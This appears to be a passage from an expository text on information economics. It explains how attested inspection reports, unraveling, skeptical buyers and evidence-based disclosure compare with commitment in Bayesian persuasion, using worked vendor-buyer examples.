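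The best test may leave the receiver with a belief that the sender could improve in this way. Dai and colleagues prove that the receiver can then be so uncertain about how many extra experiments the sender can run that no equilibrium gives the sender its commitment payoff. In the proof, a sender with the capacity to run one more experiment than another can copy the other's strategy, then use the extra run to learn the state and show the result only if it helps. If the less capable sender got the commitment payoff, the more capable one would get at least a fixed amount more. With enough possible capacities, those gains would add up to more than any sender can earn, which is a contradiction.

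This result appears to conflict with Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument that a sender who has run the optimal experiment never wants to gather more information. In his later review, Kamenica adds that a prosecutor can build any follow-up investigation into the original one. Both arguments assume that the receiver also sees the follow-up results. Dai and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their sender can hide those results.

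### Could the vendor promise to show everything?

The vendor could promise in advance to run the pipeline once and show the report, whatever the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow count contracts and reputation among the possible sources of commitment. But if the pipeline returns a fail, the vendor gains by deleting the report and trying again, and the buyer will not see the breach. The promise is therefore cheap talk unless something exposes or penalizes the breach.

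Even a legal duty to report everything may not ensure that results are reported on time. Dai and colleagues cite a count by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results to US regulators between 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 per cent met the one-year deadline. Late results are not necessarily unfavorable, so this figure does not measure how often companies hide bad news.

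A buyer may also trust a promise only partly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that follows an official reporting rule with some probability, and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. A firm deciding how much to invest sees the message but doesn't know whether the bank followed the rule. Similarly, suppose a vendor keeps its promise with probability x, whether its component is sound or flawed, and otherwise redraws until it gets a pass.

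Suppose x = 0.8 and the pipeline passes every sound component and 2/7 of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 components, 300 are sound and all pass. Of the 700 flawed ones, 560 belong to vendors who keep their promise, and 160 of those pass. The other 140 belong to vendors who break it, and all of them end up with a pass. Half of the 600 passes come from sound components, so the buyer adopts after a pass, and the chance of adoption is still 0.6. The vendor makes up for the buyer's doubts by using a stricter pipeline than the 3/7 test.

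This stops working when x falls to 4/7. Below that, the promise-breakers with flawed components outnumber all the sound components, so if a pipeline sometimes passes flawed components, a pass leaves the buyer's belief that the component is sound below 1/2. The vendor then does best with a pipeline that never passes a flawed component, and the chance of adoption drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

Repeated dealings can make the promise easier to check, because the buyer can compare the share of passes with what the test should produce, which a buyer of a single component cannot do. Kamenica's example of a school that commits to a grading policy depends on employers knowing how the school assigns grades across many students. If a vendor submits 1,000 components to one buyer under the 3/7 test, the buyer should expect about 600 passes. If all 1,000 reports are passes, the buyer can tell that the vendor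 has been selecting reports, but not which ones it redrew.

A commitment to make payments may also substitute for a commitment to report. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) considers a sender who can bind itself to make payments but not to follow a disclosure rule. If the sender can randomize these payment commitments in private, its best payoff equals that of a sender in Bayesian persuasion, though the two games differ. This still requires commitment, because the receiver has to be sure that the sender will pay. A vendor would need an enforceable contract for that in addition to its attested reports.

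## Why silence can give the sender away: the unraveling argument

A vendor with attested reports and no commitment can keep a report to itself, but a buyer who knows the report exists can draw a conclusion from its absence. In the example with perfect evidence, the buyer rejected any component that came without proof. That example had only two cases, sound and flawed. With more cases, the same inference applies to each in turn, from the best to the worst, which economists call unraveling.

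### Five scores

Suppose the certified pipeline gives a component a score from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally likely. The vendor has run the pipeline exactly once, holds the attested report, and can show it for free or say nothing. The buyer knows all this except the score, and pays a price equal to the score it expects, so a vendor that shows a 4 receives 4.

If vendors never showed their reports, the buyer would learn nothing from silence and would pay every vendor the average, (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3. But then a vendor with a 4 or a 5 would earn more by showing its report. A buyer who works this out knows that a silent vendor has at most a 3, so it pays a silent vendor only 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. Now the vendor with a 3, who had nothing to gain before, also earns more by showing its report.

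| Scores that stay silent | What silence is worth | Who gains by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The vendor whose component scored 1 receives 1 whether or not it shows the report. The buyer ends up paying every vendor its component's score.

The rounds are steps in reasoning, and nobody has to play them out. The end point also has a direct proof. Let s be the price that the buyer pays for silence in equilibrium. Every vendor with a score above s shows its report, so all silent vendors have scores of s or less. The buyer pays their average score, so that average is s, which is possible only if every silent vendor scores exactly s. But if s were above 1, the vendor with a score of 1 would stay silent and pull the average below s. So s must be 1.

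The scores do not have to be equally likely. Suppose 96 per cent of components score 5 and 1 per cent have each of the other scores. A silent vendor at first gets a price of 4.9, so only vendors with a 5 gain by showing their reports, and they gain just a tenth of a point. Once they show them, the price for silent vendors falls to 2.5, and vendors with a 4 or a 3 show theirs. The price then falls to 1.5, vendors with a 2 show theirs, and it ends at 1, as before.

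When all scores are equally likely, vendors earn 3 on average whether they all show their reports or all hide them, so a vendor that had not yet read its report would not care which happened. The vendors with a 1 or a 2 lose from unraveling but cannot stop it, because the vendors with a 4 or a 5 have no reason to hide their reports.

### Grossman's monopolist and Milgrom's salesman

The argument comes from two 1981 papers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers by leaving things out, and what a law requiring disclosure adds to a law against lying. He chose a single seller since competition makes the question easy, because good sellers would set themselves apart from bad ones. He also assumed that the seller and customer would never deal again, which gives the seller the strongest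 reason to conceal.

In Grossman's model, the seller knows the quality of the product and can make any true statement about it, however vague. Customers can check the statement for free after the sale, for example by counting the apples in a box. If the box can hold up to 100 apples and the label gives no number, customers should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should read "at least six" as exactly six.

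His proof works by contradiction. Suppose two sellers of different quality make the same statement. The customer pays a price that is right on average, so the better seller receives less than its product is worth. But that seller could have proved its exact quality and received the full value, so it would not have made the shared statement. The customer can reason this way without any past experience of the seller. Under these assumptions, a disclosure law gives customers no benefit beyond that of a law against lying.

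Grossman also considered sellers who cannot prove their quality at a reasonable cost. If customers can see whether the product breaks down, a warranty can take the place of proof. Customers infer that a seller offering less than full cover has low quality, so even the worst seller offers full cover. A vendor whose inspection report contains trade secrets could promise to pay for any flaw that turns up.

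*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a buyer who chooses how many units to buy from a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity. The salesman has a fixed number of pieces of data about the product, and he can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. Milgrom proved that at every sequential equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. A sequential equilibrium requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every report, including unexpected ones.

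Milgrom's proof uses the same averaging rule that limited the vendor's choice of tests. A salesman can always report all his data, so whatever he does report must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But the buyer's estimates, averaged over everything the salesman might hold, must equal the average quality. Since no estimate is too low and the average is right, none can be too high, so every report leaves the buyer with the estimate that the full data would have given.

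Milgrom called the buyer's attitude in this equilibrium "extreme skepticism." The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavorable as it could be, given what he has said. In general, skepticism means attributing silence or vagueness to the worst type of sender that could have chosen it.

He also pointed out the model's strong assumption that the buyer can verify both each piece of data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". An attestation lets the buyer verify only the pieces of data.

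In a variation, the buyer knows how much data there is but can take in only some of it. Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a buyer knows that a vendor holds ten attested reports but has time to read only three, the vendor will show its best three, and the buyer should assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of them.

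### What attested reports need for unraveling

The five scores unraveled because the example met several conditions, which attestation does not guarantee.

- The buyer knows that the vendor holds a report. If the vendor might not have run the pipeline, silence has an innocent explanation, and Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, notes that unraveling fails in models where the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has none. The buyer has to know this from something other than the attestation, such as a contract under which it orders the inspection itself.

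- Showing the report costs nothing. In the third round of the example, the vendor with a 2 gained only half a point, so a higher cost could stop the chain there. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) has a general version, in which a fully disclosing equilibrium exists only if a sender's value net of the disclosure cost is never negative. Producing an attestation may cost a few cents, but an inspection report might tell competitors how the software works or tell attackers where it is weak.

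- The buyer is skeptical. If it kept paying 3 for silence, vendors with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent and the buyer would overpay them. Whether real buyers are skeptical enough is a question for experiments. A buyer that compares only the reports it receives, and ignores vendors that sent none, is not skeptical in this sense, even if it checks every signature.

- Every vendor wants to look better in the same direction. A vendor with a 1 and a vendor with a 5 would both like the buyer to believe in a 5. This may fail if several audiences see the same report. For example, a high score for a tool that finds security holes may attract customers but also the attention of an export regulator, so some vendors would prefer to seem less capable than they are.

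- The evidence is fine enough for each vendor to separate itself from those below. The vendor with a 3 has to be able to prove "3", or at least "3 or more". Suppose the pipeline reported only "3 or more" or "below 3". The buyer would pay 4 for the first verdict, the average of 3, 4 and 5, and a vendor that knew from its own tests that it deserved a 5 could not prove it.

Even when all five conditions hold, unraveling shows the buyer only the pipeline's verdict on each component, and some of those verdicts may be wrong.

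### The general theorem

The condition that every sender wants to look better in the same direction is stricter than necessary. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives the general requirements for a skeptical reading. Its model allows any number of players, who publicly and simultaneously announce evidence about their types and then play a game with each other. The vendor and the buyer are a simple case with one informed player.

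They start from a fully revealing equilibrium, in which every type makes itself known, and ask which types would like to pass as another. A type wants to masquerade as another if it would gain from being taken for that type instead of itself. The masquerade relation is the set of all such pairs of types, and it can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each type to every type it wants to masquerade as. With the five scores, arrows run from every score to every higher one.

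The worst-case type in a message's certifiable set is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as, so no arrow from within the set points to it. Among the vendors who could say "3 or more", it is the vendor with a 3. Skepticism means that the receiver attributes a vague message to the worst-case type of the set that could have sent it, so nobody in that set can gain by being vague.

An evidence base is a set of messages, a different one for each type, in which each type's message certifies a set where that type is the worst-case type. The messages "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on up to "at least 5" form an evidence base for the five scores. The five attested reports also form one, since each can come only from the vendor that holds it.

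Hagenbach and colleagues prove that a fully revealing equilibrium needs an evidence base, in which every type has a message that no other type wanting to be taken for it can send. If a type had no such message, some other type that wanted to be taken for it could and would copy whatever it sent, and the receiver could not tell the two apart.

This is why secret extra reports can prevent full disclosure. If the buyer would pay more to a vendor that holds only a pass, a vendor that also holds a fail would want to be mistaken for that vendor and can show the same pass. There is then no evidence base, so no fully revealing equilibrium exists, however skeptical the buyer is.

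The main theorem concerns equilibria in which the receiver attributes any unexpected message to a single type with certainty. A fully revealing equilibrium of this kind exists if and only if each player has an evidence base and every certifiable set has a worst-case type. In this equilibrium, each type sends its message from the evidence base, and the receiver attributes every other message to a worst-case type. If some certifiable set had no worst-case type, then whichever type in the set the receiver picked, another would want to be mistaken for it and would send the message.

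Every finite set of types has a worst-case type exactly when the arrows contain no cycle, meaning that no path along them leads from a type back to itself. In games without cycles, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if there is an evidence base, even if the receiver may hold uncertain beliefs after an unexpected message. Adding new kinds of evidence to such a game never rules out full revelation, though it can in a game with a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example with four types in which full revelation is possible until the sender gains a new message proving that its type is one of a particular three. Those three have no worst-case type, so the receiver cannot interpret the new message skeptically.

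Many games satisfy the condition even though senders do not all want to look as good as possible. A vendor with a 2 might like to be taken for a 3 but not for a 5, because the buyer would then give it work it could not do. If every vendor wants to look somewhat better than it is, every arrow points upward and the lowest score in any set is that set's worst-case type. Hagenbach and colleagues also apply their theorem to committees whose members can show evidence before they vote. Full revelation is possible under any voting rule if members' information is independent and new evidence moves all of them in the same direction, even when they disagree about how much evidence is enough.

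### When wishes form a cycle

If a sender's payoff from being taken for a given type does not depend on its own type, all its types agree about which beliefs are better, so they cannot form a cycle of wishes. This is true of the vendor that only wants a sale. A cycle requires a sender whose wishes depend on its own type.

Suppose a component comes in version A, B or C, each equally likely, and an attested report identifies the version. The buyer assigns the component to job A, B or C, and earns 1 if the job matches the version and 0 otherwise. Because each job comes with a different support contract, the vendor's profit depends on both the version and the job:

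| True version | Buyer assigns job A | Buyer assigns job B | Buyer assigns job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A vendor that shows its report always earns 0, because the buyer then assigns the matching job. A vendor with version A would like to be taken for B, one with B for C, and one with C for A. Each can prove its version, so an evidence base exists.

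No fully revealing equilibrium exists, because some vendor gains by staying silent whatever the buyer assumes about silent vendors. If the buyer assumes a silent vendor has version A, a vendor with version C will stay silent and earn 2. If the buyer assumes B, the vendor with version A will stay silent, and if the buyer assumes C, the vendor with version B will. The buyer can't prevent this by choosing a job at random. Each column of the table adds up to 1, so for any mixture of jobs the three vendors' profits from silence also add up to 1, and at least one vendor earns more than the 0 it would get by disclosing.

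In one equilibrium, all three vendors stay silent. The buyer then chooses each job a third of the time and is right a third of the time. Every vendor earns (0 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3, more than it would earn by showing its report. The buyer learns nothing, even though attestation works perfectly in this example and the buyer knows that the report exists and costs nothing to show. Laboratory evidence is consistent with this result. In *Communication with evidence in the lab*, Hagenbach and Perez (2018) found that receivers did better in games without cycles and senders did better in games with them.

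A receiver can sometimes escape a cycle if it has an option that every sender dislikes. Hagenbach and colleagues describe an expert whose evidence favors one of two policies and who secretly prefers one of them, possibly the other one. An expert whose evidence goes against its preference wants the receiver to think it has the opposite evidence. This can happen in both directions, so silence has no worst-case type. But the receiver can also keep the status quo. Suppose it likes the status quo at least as well as choosing a policy at random, and every expert likes the status quo less than either policy. The receiver can then respond to silence by changing nothing, and the experts reveal what they know. This response rests on the belief that the evidence is equally likely to favor either policy, so the receiver punishes silence without blaming any one type. The buyer of the three versions could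 likewise refuse to buy from a silent vendor, provided that vendors lose more from a refusal than from the worst job.

### One revealing equilibrium, or only revealing ones

The theorem of Hagenbach and colleagues shows that a fully revealing equilibrium exists. If other equilibria also exist, a buyer cannot count on disclosure even when the theorem applies. Milgrom's result is stronger because it covers every sequential equilibrium of his game. The proof for the five scores also covers every equilibrium, since it started from an arbitrary equilibrium price for silence and showed that the price had to be 1.

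The unraveling result depends on the choice of equilibrium concept. Milgrom's game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore every report and the salesman never reports anything useful, since neither gains by changing only their own behavior. Milgrom considered this equilibrium unreasonable because a buyer would not really ignore precise and relevant data, and sequential equilibrium rules it out.

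Titova and Zhang trace the stronger result to two assumptions in the early papers. The sender always gains when the receiver takes a higher action, and the receiver has a rich range of actions, such as any quantity, so a slightly better report always earns slightly more. With finitely many actions, their model still has a fully revealing equilibrium, but it may have other equilibria too. For instance, suppose the buyer of the scored component can only buy at a fixed price or decline, and buys when it expects a score of 3 or more. Then all five vendors can stay silent and make the sale.

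The sender may also prefer to leave the receiver unsure. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) describe an incumbent politician who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing successor would be right for the situation, and can prove which or say nothing. The two cases are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from electing the right challenger, 0 from electing the wrong one and 0.9 from re-electing the incumbent, who cares only about staying in office. If he is silent in both cases, either challenger is worth 0.5 to the voter on average, so the voter re-elects the incumbent.

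In another equilibrium, the voter learns everything. The voter takes silence as a near-certain sign of, say, the left-wing case, and elects the left-wing challenger when the incumbent says nothing. The incumbent loses whatever he does, so he may as well reveal the truth. The masquerade relation has no arrows in this game because the incumbent loses office if he is taken for either type, so the theorem's conditions hold. But the relation covers only the wish to pass for another definite type, and this incumbent wants the voter to stay uncertain.

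Gieczewski and Titova find the revealing equilibrium implausible because both types have the same reason to be silent, so the voter has no reason to suspect one more than the other. They propose a test called coalition-proofness, which an equilibrium fails if a group of types could announce a joint change of conduct that only they are able and willing to join, and that would benefit every member once the receiver understood who had joined. Here both types could announce that they will stay silent whatever the facts, so only the equilibrium with silence passes. Other researchers often select the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, which in this game is full revelation, so the prediction depends on the criterion used.

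Their second example is closer to an inspection report, which often contains more than a verdict. A sender has high or low quality and a private detail, A or B, that it would rather not reveal. All four combinations are equally likely. The sender earns the square root of the probability the receiver assigns to high quality, and loses 2 if the receiver becomes certain of the detail. Under full revelation, a high-quality sender earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a low-quality one earns −2. If all stay silent, each earns √0.5, or about 0.71. If high-quality senders can prove their quality without revealing the detail, they do so and earn 1, while low-quality senders earn 0, which is the coalition-proof outcome.

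An attestation that covers a whole text can prevent that outcome. If one report contains both the verdict and the detail, a high-quality vendor has to show both or neither, and it would earn −1 by disclosing and 0.71 by staying silent. All vendors can then stay silent in equilibrium, even though the buyer knows that each holds a report. If the pipeline issued the verdict as a separate attested report, high-quality vendors would be willing to show it.

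A buyer's skepticism can also lead vendors to stay silent when the buyer does not know how many reports exist. Jiang considers a hedge fund that trades privately for an unknown time before it seeks outside investors, and can show them only the most recent part of its record. In one equilibrium, the fund shows nothing, because investors would assume that any returns it showed followed a long run of losses. Vendors would likewise have no reason to show an attested pass to a buyer who assumed they had deleted many fails. Jiang rules out this equilibrium by assuming that receivers take unexpected evidence at face value and that senders disclose everything whenever they lose nothing by it.

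When the buyer does know that there is exactly one report, it can remove much of this doubt by publishing its rule beforehand, for example that it will treat a missing report as a score of 1. In the five-score example, the buyer has no reason to regret this rule, because if every vendor with a 2 or more shows its report, the silent vendors all have a 1.

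## When evidence gives the sender as much as commitment would

When the buyer knows that a report exists and reads silence skeptically, the vendor gains nothing by hiding it. This suggests a reply to the argument that attestation falls short of commitment. In some games, a vendor that is free to withhold shows everything anyway and earns as much as one that has committed. The commitment payoff then follows from equilibrium and does not have to be assumed.

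### One run that the buyer knows about

The 3/7 test above is one such case. If the buyer knows that the vendor ran the test exactly once, the buyer treats silence as a fail, and the chance of adoption is 0.6, the same as with commitment.

This is unraveling applied to reports instead of components. The vendor's type is "holds a pass" or "holds a fail". A vendor with a pass can prove that it has one, but not that its component is sound, because half of the passes belong to flawed components. *Disclosure of endogenous information* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that a sender whose information is fully verifiable reveals everything it has acquired. The sender still has influence because it chooses what information to acquire, as the vendor does when it picks the 3/7 test over a perfect one.

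The outcome does not depend on the buyer's indifference after a pass. If the test passed 42 per cent of flawed components instead of 3/7, a pass would raise the buyer's belief to just over 1/2, so the buyer would strictly prefer to adopt. Vendors with a pass would then show it in every equilibrium, and the buyer would adopt with probability 0.594.

A prosecutor who knows the state and chooses among verifiable messages cannot sustain the same outcome, because with an innocent defendant he would always send the message that brings a conviction. Titova and Zhang show that the difference comes from who randomizes. In an extension of their model, a machine attaches a random label to each case, and the sender can prove facts about the label. Suppose a sound component gets a random label from 1 to 300 and a flawed one from 301 to 1,000. Every vendor with a label of 600 or less proves that it is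 in this range, and the buyer adopts. This group contains all the sound components and 3/7 of the flawed ones. A vendor with label 750 also wants the buyer to adopt, but it cannot prove that its label is 600 or less. When the receiver has two actions and there are finitely many states, every commitment outcome is an equilibrium outcome of this game.

A pipeline that samples its words at random serves the same purpose as the label, as long as the vendor gets only one draw. The buyer can limit the vendor to one draw by fixing the input, the prompt and the random number. Receiver-private delivery would also give 0.6, and the buyer would not have to infer anything from silence.

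The vendor may already know whether its component is flawed when it chooses the pipeline, whereas the sender in Bayesian persuasion chooses an experiment before learning the state. Titova and Zhang cite work by Koessler and Skreta on senders who choose after learning it, and the 3/7 outcome is still an equilibrium in that case. A vendor with a sound component is certain to pass the 3/7 test, so it has no reason to choose a stricter one. A vendor with a flawed component would prefer a more lenient test, but the buyer can take the choice of any other pipeline as a sign of a flaw, unless the result proves otherwise. In another equilibrium, the buyer takes the choice of the 3/7 test itself as a sign of a flaw and insists on a perfect test, and the chance of adoption is 0.3.

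### Proving part of the truth

The vendor can also reach 0.6 without randomness if quality comes in many degrees and the vendor can prove vague but true statements about it. An earlier version of Titova and Zhang's paper, written by Titova alone in 2022, shows this with a prosecutor and degrees of guilt.

In the vendor's case, suppose the certified pipeline gives each component a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. The buyer wants the 30 per cent of components that score 0.7 or more. Vendors with a score of 0.4 or more prove "at least 0.4", and the others prove "at most 0.4". Sixty per cent of vendors can prove "at least 0.4", and half of those have a component the buyer wants, so the buyer adopts. A vendor with a 0.3 cannot prove "at least 0.4", and a vendor with a 0.5 gains nothing by proving something else, because the buyer already adopts.

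The buyer still adopts 3/7 of the components it does not want, the same share as with the random test. But now the score determines which ones, so no vendor has to accept a rejection it could have avoided by sending another message. Rerunning the pipeline does not help either, provided it always gives the same component the same score.

Titova and Zhang give general conditions for a receiver with finitely many actions and a sender who cares only about which action the receiver takes. The sender can get its commitment payoff in equilibrium exactly when some outcome that is optimal under commitment meets two conditions:

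- In every state, the sender does at least as well as it would by proving the state outright. Otherwise it would prove the state.
- In every state, the receiver takes one particular action for certain, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero.

The 3/7 test with two states fails the second condition, because the buyer adopts some flawed components and rejects others. The buyer could produce the same mixture by randomizing, but it randomizes only when indifferent, and the commitment payoff requires it to break ties in the sender's favor.

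With two actions and a continuous range of states, both conditions can always be met, so evidence is worth as much to the sender as commitment. With only a few states, the sender may do worse with evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of components are sound, 20 per cent have minor flaws and 50 per cent have serious ones, and the buyer wants only the sound ones. Vendors of components in the first two groups can prove "no serious flaws". Three in five of those components are sound, so the buyer adopts, and the chance of adoption is 0.5. With commitment, the vendor could also pass one in five of the seriously flawed components and raise that chance to 0.6. Titova and Zhang prove that, when the receiver has two actions, this gap vanishes as the probability of each single state goes to zero.

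Whether a vendor can be vague depends on what the attestation covers. If the attested report includes the exact score and the vendor must show all of it or nothing, a vendor with a 0.5 can only reveal the 0.5 or stay silent. Vendors with 0.7 or more show their reports, the buyer rejects the rest, and the chance of adoption falls to 0.3. To reach 0.6, the vendor needs a separate attested statement such as "at least 0.4", or a zero-knowledge proof, which proves cryptographically that a claim about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. A buyer who can specify the inspection would therefore ask for exact scores.

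### A buyer with few options

A buyer who can only adopt or reject doesn't reward a vendor for slightly raising the score it expects, unlike the buyer who paid a price equal to that expected score. A vendor with a score of 0.9 makes the sale by proving "at least 0.4", and gains nothing by proving that it scored higher than a vendor with a 0.45.

Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study a receiver with a few more options. In their example, a buyer can buy nothing, a product, or a bundle of the product and an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants the product if it expects a quality of at least 1/2, and the bundle if it expects at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and p from the product alone.

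When p is 0.5, the seller's best committed plan sorts qualities as follows:

- Below 0.25, the buyer buys nothing.
- From 0.31 to 0.69, it buys the product alone. The average quality in this group is exactly 1/2.
- From 0.25 to 0.31, and above 0.69, it buys the bundle. The average here is exactly 3/4.

The plan mixes some poor products with the best ones, which lowers the average quality to the minimum at which the buyer still takes the bundle. The seller can carry it out with evidence alone. The best product in the middle group has a quality of 0.69, so proving its exact quality would not sell the bundle.

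When p is 0.6, the middle group in the best committed plan runs from 0.17 to 0.83. A seller with quality 0.8 would then leave the group, prove the 0.8, and sell the bundle for 1 instead of 0.6. The best plan that survives in equilibrium ends the middle group at 3/4. The cost to the seller is small, as the expected profits show:

| Profit from the product alone | Full disclosure | Best equilibrium | Commitment |
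|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.609 | 0.6125 |

Shishkin and colleagues prove that, with three or more actions, evidence is enough to give the sender the commitment payoff if the sender's payoff rises steeply enough towards the top actions. In this example, that means p is low enough. They also revisit Milgrom's salesman, whose buyer could buy any fraction of a unit. If the buyer must buy whole units, the salesman may again reach the commitment payoff by withholding.

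These plans need unusual evidence. To sell the bundle when quality is 0.3, the seller has to prove that quality is "between 0.25 and 0.31, or above 0.69". An inspection pipeline is more likely to certify statements of the form "at least x". With only those statements, a seller with a better product can prove everything that a seller with a worse one can, so the bundle cannot sell at quality 0.3 without also selling at 0.5. This limits the seller's earnings to at most 0.5 when p is 0.5.

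### Senders who gain nothing by revealing themselves

Sometimes a sender does not want full disclosure. Suppose a vendor sets the price of a piece of software, and only the customer knows how much the software is worth to it. The customer is the sender because it holds the evidence. If it proves exactly how much it values the software, the vendor charges that amount and the customer gains nothing from the purchase.

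Vague evidence can still help. Suppose the customer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With no evidence, the vendor charges 1/2 and earns 0.25 on average, while the customer gains 0.125. Now suppose customers with values below 1/2 can prove that their values are in that range. The vendor charges them 1/4 and still charges the others 1/2. The customer's average gain rises to 0.156 and the vendor's average profit to 0.3125. Customers with high values cannot prove "below 1/2", and the vendor deters any unexpected message by charging the highest value consistent with it.

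*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) calls a pair of payoffs, one for the sender and one for the receiver, achievable if some way of informing the receiver would produce it. Its main theorem shows that, for every achievable pair, some equilibrium of the disclosure game has payoffs as close to that pair as one likes, provided three conditions hold. First, the sender never does strictly better when the receiver knows its type than when the receiver holds any other belief that allows for that type. Second, every message has a worst-case type. Third, types vary continuously, and the receiver's best responses are not too sensitive to small changes in belief. Under these conditions, committing to an experiment would bring the sender almost nothing extra.

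The proof also has to handle experiments that randomly send one type's evidence to two different groups, because a sender who chooses its own message would pick the group that is better for it. Ali and colleagues replace each such experiment with one that cuts the types into many small blocks and assigns each block to a single group. This isn't possible with only two types, such as a customer whose value is either high or low, and the customer may then get nothing from disclosure even though a suitable experiment would help it. The result holds approximately if there are many types and each is unlikely.

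The software vendor in the running example does not meet the first condition, since the owner of a sound component gains by proving it. Ali and colleagues show what can go wrong in such cases. In their example, the sender always prefers a higher action, and the receiver matches the action to the type. The type is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sender's payoff is the square root of the action. If every type stayed silent, the sender would earn √0.5, or about 0.71, but unraveling forces full disclosure, which gives the sender 0.67 on average. The sender would do better if it could commit to silence, but evidence gives it no way to do that.

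### Reports that prove only part of what the sender knows

So far, either the receiver has known which pipeline the vendor used or the vendor has known the state. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) considers a sender who chooses a test in secret and can prove only certain things about the result. The state is either good or bad, and the sender wants the receiver to think it is good.

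In his example, the probability of the good state is 1/4. The sender earns 0 if the receiver's belief is below 0.4, 1 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 3 if it is 0.8 or higher. With commitment, the sender would choose a test that leaves the belief at either 0 or 0.8. The belief is 0.8 with probability 0.25 / 0.8, or 0.3125, so the sender earns 0.94 on average.

Now suppose the sender can either stay silent or prove "my own belief is at least 0.5". The receiver will not read this proof as 0.8, because the sender would then secretly switch to a more lenient test, whose good result means only 0.7, and could send the same proof more often. This temptation ends only when the good result means exactly 0.5, so the receiver reads the proof as 0.5. Escudé shows that the receiver is as skeptical as the evidence allows and learns everything the sender has found out, though the sender may not have found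 out much.

The sender's payoff therefore depends on what it can prove:

| The only thing that the sender can prove | Chance of a good result | Sender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief at least 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Belief at least 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| The state is good for certain | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A proof of "at least 0.8" is as good as commitment here, because the weakest test that allows the proof is exactly as strong as the sender needs. More generally, Escudé finds that the sender can always match its commitment payoff if, whatever it has learned, it has a message that no sender with a lower belief could send. In that sense, making reports more verifiable is like giving the sender more commitment power. The last row is best for a receiver who values information, because there the sender has to find out the truth to prove anything.

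A certification badge would work like the first row if it proved only that some approved pipeline had passed a component. Vendors would choose the most lenient approved pipeline, and buyers would value every badge as if it came from that pipeline. Naming the pipeline in the attestation removes this problem.

Being able to prove more can also hurt the sender. Suppose that at first it can't prove anything that would get a better response than the receiver would give based on the prior alone. In its best equilibrium, the sender then learns nothing and says nothing. Once the receiver knows that the sender can prove good news, it doubts a claim of ignorance, and the sender's payoff may fall.

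Escudé assumes that the sender's final belief determines what the sender can prove, which is too strict for attested reports that a vendor can delete. A vendor that sees one fail from the 3/7 test knows that its component is flawed, so its belief that the component is sound is 0. But it can delete that report, run the test again, and show the next pass. It then has the same evidence as a vendor that passed on the first run.

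### The sender's favorite equilibrium need not happen

Most of these results show that the commitment payoff is possible. In the example with scores between 0 and 1, the vendor gets 0.6 if the buyer accepts "at least 0.4". But the buyer may instead read that statement as Grossman's customers would, as coming from a vendor with exactly 0.4, and reject it. Vendors with 0.7 or more would then prove that much, and the others would fail to sell. This is also an equilibrium, as is any cutoff in between:

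| Lowest score that the buyer accepts | Chance of adoption | Chance that the buyer decides rightly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The vendor prefers the first row and the buyer the last. Shishkin and colleagues also find, in a more general game, that the sender's equilibrium payoff can take any value from its payoff under full revelation to its payoff in its favorite equilibrium. Attestation determines which statements the vendor can prove, but not how the buyer will interpret vague ones.

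In Grossman's model, a disclosure law added nothing to a law against lying. But if the buyer can only adopt or reject, a duty to show exact scores moves the outcome from whichever row the parties had settled on to the last row. Similarly, Ali and colleagues conclude that letting insurance customers show their genetic test results could bring those customers close to the best outcome any disclosure rule could give them, or leave them worse off than if they could show nothing, depending on the equilibrium.

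The buyer can influence the choice by announcing before the inspection that it will accept no report weaker than "at least 0.7". Vendors with lower scores then have no message that would change its mind, and it has no reason to go back on the announcement. A vendor that sells to many buyers might be better placed to establish "at least 0.4" as the usual standard. The theory does not determine which standard prevails.

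## When the receiver cannot tell whether a report exists

Unraveling occurs only if the buyer knows that the vendor has a report, and the buyer cannot learn this from attestation. A silent vendor may be hiding a poor score, or it may never have run the pipeline.

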